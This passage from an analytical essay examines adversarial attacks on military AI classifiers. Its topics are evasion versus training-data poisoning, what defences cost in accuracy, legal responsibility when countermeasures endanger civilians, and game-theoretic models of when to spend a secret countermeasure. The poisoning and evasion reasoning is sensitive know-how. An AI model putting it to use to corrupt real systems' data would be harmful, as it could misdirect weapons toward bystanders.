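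These results don't rule out that striped paint protects trucks in Ukraine. An attack drone has to approach its target, so it may pass through the range at which the paint works. The same paint would probably do little against an aircraft watching from several kilometres away.

Crude methods can also do better than sophisticated ones. The RAND researchers tried to thwart a program that identified speakers in unaltered Mandarin recordings with 82% accuracy. An optimised attack, which added static too faint to notice, lowered the accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound, lowered it to 32%. Even a 10% reduction, which a listener would not notice, lowered accuracy significantly.

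This comparison was somewhat unfair to the optimised attack, because its designers had built it to fool transcription programs. The crude changes were also easier to detect when the researchers compared recordings statistically. A defender might therefore use the crude method to hide a speaker once, and the optimised one when the method has to keep working over time.

According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyber attacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the algorithm, if the attacker can get into the system. For example, an intruder who can alter a drone's video feed may also be able to switch it off.

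### Evasion or poisoning

Evasion and poisoning attacks are hard to compare because evasion changes a single input, while poisoning changes the whole model. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US Marine Corps thesis, proposed a way to compare their strength. Strom ran both attacks on simple classifiers using simulated data, calculated the ratio between an evasion attack and an equivalent poisoning attack, and looked at how that ratio varied with the distance between the two groups being classified.

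In an invented example, a classifier gives each vehicle a score. Civilian vehicles in its training data average 0 and military ones average 10, and it labels anything above the midpoint, 5, as military. A truck that scores 10 can evade the classifier by lowering its score by just over 5.

To get the same truck through unaltered, a poisoner has to raise the midpoint above 10, so the military average has to rise above 20. If the poisoner can insert images that score 30 and label them "military", it needs slightly more of them than there are genuine military images. That is a lot of poison, but it would let every similar truck through.

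The choice then depends on the number of trucks. If altering a truck costs 1 unit and poisoning the data costs 300, poisoning is cheaper for more than 300 trucks. If poisoning has only a 50% chance of working, it is justified only for more than 600 trucks. The defender cannot get these costs or probabilities from simulated data, because they depend on who collects the images and how carefully the collectors check them.

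Access to training data may be easier than it sounds. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of anti-AI countermeasures, Kwik (2024) notes that military images are scarce and that developers may rely on public collections or outside labellers. Even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones.

### What protection costs the defender's own algorithm

A defender may also need to protect its own algorithms. Adversarial training usually makes an algorithm somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the RAND study gives figures for two other protections.

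One countermeasure was to scramble the pixels of every image in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20%. The other was to divide the training data among three models, use one and keep two in reserve in case someone stole the first. Each model had less data, so its accuracy against an attacker with no inside knowledge was 10 to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything.

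If an attacker stole the single model, its accuracy would fall to 8%. Replacing a stolen model with one from the reserve therefore gains about 3 points, while dividing the data loses about 7 points if there is no theft. If only accuracy under attack counts, the reserve is worthwhile only when the chance of theft is above about 70% and the owners notice the theft.

The same calculation applies to any protection that makes a model worse at ordinary work. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of normal images and 40% of attacked ones, and a hardened model on 90% and 70% (again invented). If a fraction *q* of images are attacked, the hardened model is better when:

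30 × *q* > 5 × (1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above 1/7. The defender also has to weigh the consequences of each mistake, because missing one disguised missile launcher may matter more than misclassifying a hundred lorries.

Changing the rest of the system may be cheaper than changing the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats wider system design and organisational procedures as defences, and explains when a robust model is still worth pursuing. For example, a bank that asks for a second form of identification before a large transfer is less exposed to its face recogniser's mistakes.

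### Harm to bystanders

Some countermeasures protect the defender by putting others at risk. Kwik gives the example of an army that makes an enemy's autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of soldiers.

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Some deceptions are illegal, including perfidy, which abuses an enemy's trust in legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender. An attacker must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions when its enemy uses countermeasures. But it is difficult to decide who counts as the attacker when a countermeasure causes a weapon to hit the wrong target, and both sides may escape responsibility if each blames the other.

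Kwik proposes using foreseeable harm to decide who has the main duty to take precautions. If the creator of a countermeasure can foresee that it will harm civilians, the countermeasure may itself count as an attack, and the duty may pass to the creator. Otherwise, the duty stays with whoever is using the weapon.

This helps separate two parts of the earlier red-star example, in which an army taught a classifier to recognise enemy vehicles by a painted star. The enemy only hides its tanks by removing their stars, but if it paints stars on civilian cars, it foreseeably makes those cars targets, so responsibility for the result would pass to it.

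The test is harder to apply when the effect is unpredictable. A pattern that stops a classifier from recognising a truck may make it label the truck a bus, and the crew may have no way to know. Kwik's test is also a proposed interpretation of the law, not a settled rule. Before calculating any payoffs, a defender can still use it to rule out options that would foreseeably direct fire at civilians. If civilian deaths were instead entered in the payoff table, a large enough military gain could outweigh them.

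### A broad portfolio and a narrow one

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing to attack every part of an adversary's AI. As Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reported in November 2025, the official newspaper *PLA Daily* described three kinds of target:

- **Data:** troops can feed false data to the adversary, or use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors.
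- **Algorithms:** they can design inputs that exploit weaknesses in a model or send it on fruitless searches.
- **Computing power:** they can strike data centres and communication links, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise that uses up the adversary's computing capacity.

The newspaper argued for hitting all three at once. The PLA is also training commanders to notice when their own AI is wrong and overrule it. In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, a force with AI-assisted targeting fired at decoy guns and false signatures, which revealed its own positions. By the time it thought it had destroyed the other side's artillery, it had lost more than half its own firing units. This suggests that decoys can expose an enemy's positions as well as waste its ammunition. But it was an exercise, and the commander who set the trap supplied the explanation.

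An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, takes almost the opposite approach. It argues that Australia cannot match the great powers' investment in military AI and should specialise in breaking other countries' systems. It proposes two concepts, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", to exploit AI's dependence on data and predictability.

The essay overstates how much more the United States and China spend on AI than Australia does. It says that in 2022 the United States spent and allocated about $875 billion on AI and China spent $242 billion, but its own table lists $766.6 billion and $242.4 billion as their entire defence budgets. The table puts annual spending on military AI research at up to $1.6 billion for China and $2.5 billion for the United States. The Australian fund in the comparison is worth $0.5 billion over ten years, so the gap is still large enough to support the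 argument for specialising.

Whether a broad portfolio is better depends on how the countermeasures combine. Suppose each of three countermeasures has an independent 50% chance of working. If one success is enough to disable the adversary's system, building all three instead of one raises the chance of disabling it from 50% to 87.5%. The PLA's three targets partly fit this case, because an algorithm is useless without data or computing power.

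Suppose a defender is hiding a truck from three sensors and has an independent 50% chance of fooling each one. If the adversary acts when any one sensor detects the truck, the defender has to fool all three, and its chance of success is 12.5%. If the adversary waits until at least two sensors detect it, the defender has to fool at least two, and its chance is 50%. The defender therefore needs to know how the adversary combines its sensors before deciding how many countermeasures to build.

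Failures may also not be independent. The RAND study examines a 2018 accident in which an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have missed her too. The car also discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her. Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems keep such records when sensors disagree. An adversary that follows this advice will be harder to fool with a momentary trick.

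A narrow portfolio of countermeasures makes sense for a small country if it targets something the adversary cannot easily change. AI's need for data is a better target than one classifier's vulnerability to striped patterns. But a country that relies on one method has no working countermeasure if the adversary overcomes it.

### Saving a surprise for the right moment

Using a countermeasure can teach the adversary how to defeat it. In the RAND study, the researchers added simulated small radar reflectors to vehicles in radar images, which lowered a detector's score from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. They estimate that the owners of a military system could deliver such a software update within hours, although training people may take weeks. The time needed to notice the problem varies much more, because it depends on luck and on how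 often someone checks.

A defender may therefore want to save a countermeasure for an important occasion. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that the same problem arises with double agents, broken codes and new weapons, because using any of them to surprise an enemy risks revealing it.

Axelrod illustrated the choice with a dice game in which a player waits for a high enough roll. His results match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop once, collecting $3 for each spot on that roll:

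| Lowest roll the player accepts | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | −$3.00 |

The player should wait for a three or higher. Waiting for a six takes six rolls on average, which cost $21 to win $18.

If adversaries save their surprises for important events, their ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do during those events. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large. He adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. One plausible reason is that people trust a system more after it has been right many times. A classifier that has correctly identified trucks in routine traffic for a year may fail on the first day of an offensive, because the enemy was saving its best camouflage for that day.

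### Stakes, Stealth and Persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed this idea into a model of when to use a secret way into an enemy's computers. The model applies equally well to a camouflage pattern that the adversary hasn't seen. It has three main ingredients:

- **Stakes** are how much the defender would gain by using the resource now. The defender knows today's stakes, but only the probabilities of future ones.
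- **Stealth**, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the defender uses it now.
- **Persistence**, *P*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the defender does not use it now.

The defender chooses a threshold *T* and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let *q* be the chance that this happens in any period, *G* the average gain when it does, and *w* the present value of one unit of gain a period later. The value of the resource, *V*, is:

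*V* = *q* × (*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*) × *wPV*

The first part covers periods when the defender uses the resource, and the second covers periods when it waits. Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = *q* × *G* / [(1 − *wP*) + *q* × *w* × (*P* − *S*)]

Suppose a die roll sets the importance of each month's convoy, from 1 to 6. A new pattern has a Persistence of 0.8 and a Stealth of 0.4, and *w* is 0.9. If the defender uses the pattern for convoys of importance 3 or more, *q* is 2/3 and *G* is 4.5, so the pattern is worth 3 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77. A threshold of 3 is the best choice, although a threshold of 2 is almost as good, at 5.75. Saving the pattern for convoys of importance 6 would cut its value to 2.94.

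Axelrod and Iliev's results for other cases show that Stealth and Persistence have opposite effects on the threshold:

| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |

A defender should use a resource immediately if it will probably expire anyway, or if using it reveals nothing. The defender should wait if the resource lasts well in storage but not in use, and should also wait longer if rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. In the convoy example, the best threshold rises from the third level of importance to the fourth if the six levels are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6.

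Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Its Persistence was probably low because it relied on four unknown software flaws, and someone might have found and fixed one of them at any time. Its designers made it stealthy by having it damage the centrifuges in short bursts and hide the changes from the control panel, and it avoided detection for 17 months. Given these traits and the high stakes, the best choice under the model was to use it as soon as possible, which is apparently what happened.

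The model suggests that China acted too early in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, and that it should have waited for a more important dispute. China controlled 97% of the world's exports, and that power could have lasted for years if China had not used it. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere.

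These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because the researchers estimated the stakes, Stealth and Persistence after seeing what each country did. For everyday Chinese cyber espionage, they suggest that either low Persistence or high Stealth could explain why China did not wait, an explanation flexible enough to fit most decisions to act early.

A defender has to estimate both probabilities before acting. As benchmarks, Axelrod and Iliev cite research that found attacks through unknown software flaws lasted 312 days on average, and that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of browser flaws within three years. Both figures predate AISI's tests, in which AI systems broke into a well-defended test network without help. If AI finds flaws faster, Persistence will fall, and the best choice under the model will be to use secret flaws sooner and for less important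 purposes.

A defender that already knows several places to use the same countermeasure must decide where to use it first. Weitzman's paper solves this problem using the example of a machine that can mine several gold deposits but may break down after each one. The machine should start with the deposit that has the most gold relative to the chance of a breakdown. For a countermeasure, the breakdown is exposure, after which it can't be used again. Suppose using a pattern on a road gains 10 points with a 10% chance of exposing it, and using it at a bridge gains 30 with a 50% chance. The ratios are 10 / 0.1 = 100 and 30 / 0.5 = 60, so the defender should start with the road. It then expects 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 points, compared with 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 if it starts with the bridge.

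### When to ignore a secret

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, each use of a resource has a fixed chance of exposing it. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how an opponent learns a secret from a player's moves. Their results, which Renault (2018) explains in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, apply when the two sides have exactly opposed interests and play the same game many times.

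One of Renault's examples can be illustrated by a defender with two warehouses, one in the north and one in the south, only one of which contains supplies it needs. The defender knows which one, while the adversary thinks each is equally likely. Every night the defender sends a truck to one warehouse, and the adversary's program blocks one road. A blocked truck turns back. The adversary sees where the truck goes but never learns what it carries.

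The defender scores 1 if the truck reaches the warehouse with the supplies, and 0 otherwise. If the supplies are in the north, the payoffs are:

| | Block the south road | Block the north road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive north | 1 | 0 |
| Drive south | 0 | 0 |

If the supplies are in the south, they are:

| | Block the south road | Block the north road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive north | 0 | 0 |
| Drive south | 0 | 1 |

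If the defender follows the obvious plan and drives to the warehouse that holds the supplies every night, their average falls towards 0. On the first night the adversary has to guess which road to block, so the defender averages 0.5. The truck's direction then reveals where the supplies are, and the adversary blocks that road every night afterwards.

Alternatively, the defender can ignore what it knows and choose a direction at random every night. It drives to the wrong warehouse half the time, but the adversary learns nothing. The defender averages 0.25 a night whatever the adversary does, and Aumann and Maschler's theorem shows that no strategy can guarantee more in the long run.

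In a short campaign, the defender can also use its secret at the end:

| Plan for ten nights | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Drive to the right warehouse every night | 0.5 |
| Choose at random every night | 2.5 |
| Choose at random for nine nights, then drive to the right warehouse | 2.75 |

For the general result, let *p* be the probability that the adversary gives to one of the two possibilities, and let *u*(*p*) be what the defender can secure by ignoring its secret. In the warehouse game, *u*(*p*) = *p* × (1 − *p*). If the defender's moves depend on the secret, they change the adversary's belief from *p* to one of several new beliefs *p*ᵢ, with probabilities λᵢ. These must average out to the original belief:

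Σᵢ λᵢ × *p*ᵢ = *p*

In the long run, the defender can guarantee at most the highest value of Σᵢ λᵢ × *u*(*p*ᵢ) over all such sets of beliefs. In the warehouse game, changing the adversary's belief only lowers this sum. For example, moving the belief from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75 lowers the sum from 0.25 to 0.1875.

In other games, revealing part of the secret is better than either hiding it or using it openly. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player chooses the row and its opponent chooses the column:

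| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, first case | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, first case | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Top, second case | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom, second case | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the cases are equally likely and the player ignores its secret, the opponent can limit the player to an average of 0 by choosing Right. If the player reveals the secret completely, the opponent chooses Middle in the first case and Left in the second, and the player again gets 0.

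The player can instead choose one row at the start and keep playing it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in the first case and Bottom with probability 3/4 in the second. An opponent that sees Top then puts the probability of the first case at 75%. Top's average payoffs in the three columns are 3, 1 and 1, so the player gets at least 1 a round. The player also gets at least 1 a round with Bottom.

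A defender could apply this to a blind spot in an adversary's classifier by using a safe route more often than chance, but not every time. How often depends on the payoffs. In a third example, the informed player loses nothing by using its secret openly but loses 0.25 a round by ignoring it.

Later researchers have extended the theorem. *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* shows that the informed player's payoff is the same whether it faces one long-term opponent or a series of short-term opponents that see all past moves. Replacing a surveillance system's operators therefore wouldn't erase what its owners had learned, as long as they kept records. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied games where the payoff is not necessarily a long-run average. The formula still gives the most the informed player can guarantee, but the opponent may be unable to stop that player from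 getting more.

The theorem may make a defender too cautious, because it assumes the secret is permanent. In the warehouse game, suppose the campaign ends after each night with probability *h*. Choosing the road at random until then earns an average of 0.25/*h* in total, while using the secret openly from the start earns 0.5, so random choice is better only if *h* is below one half. The comparison also changes if the adversary can see whether the truck returned with supplies. A single successful trip would then reveal the secret even if the defender had chosen the road at random.
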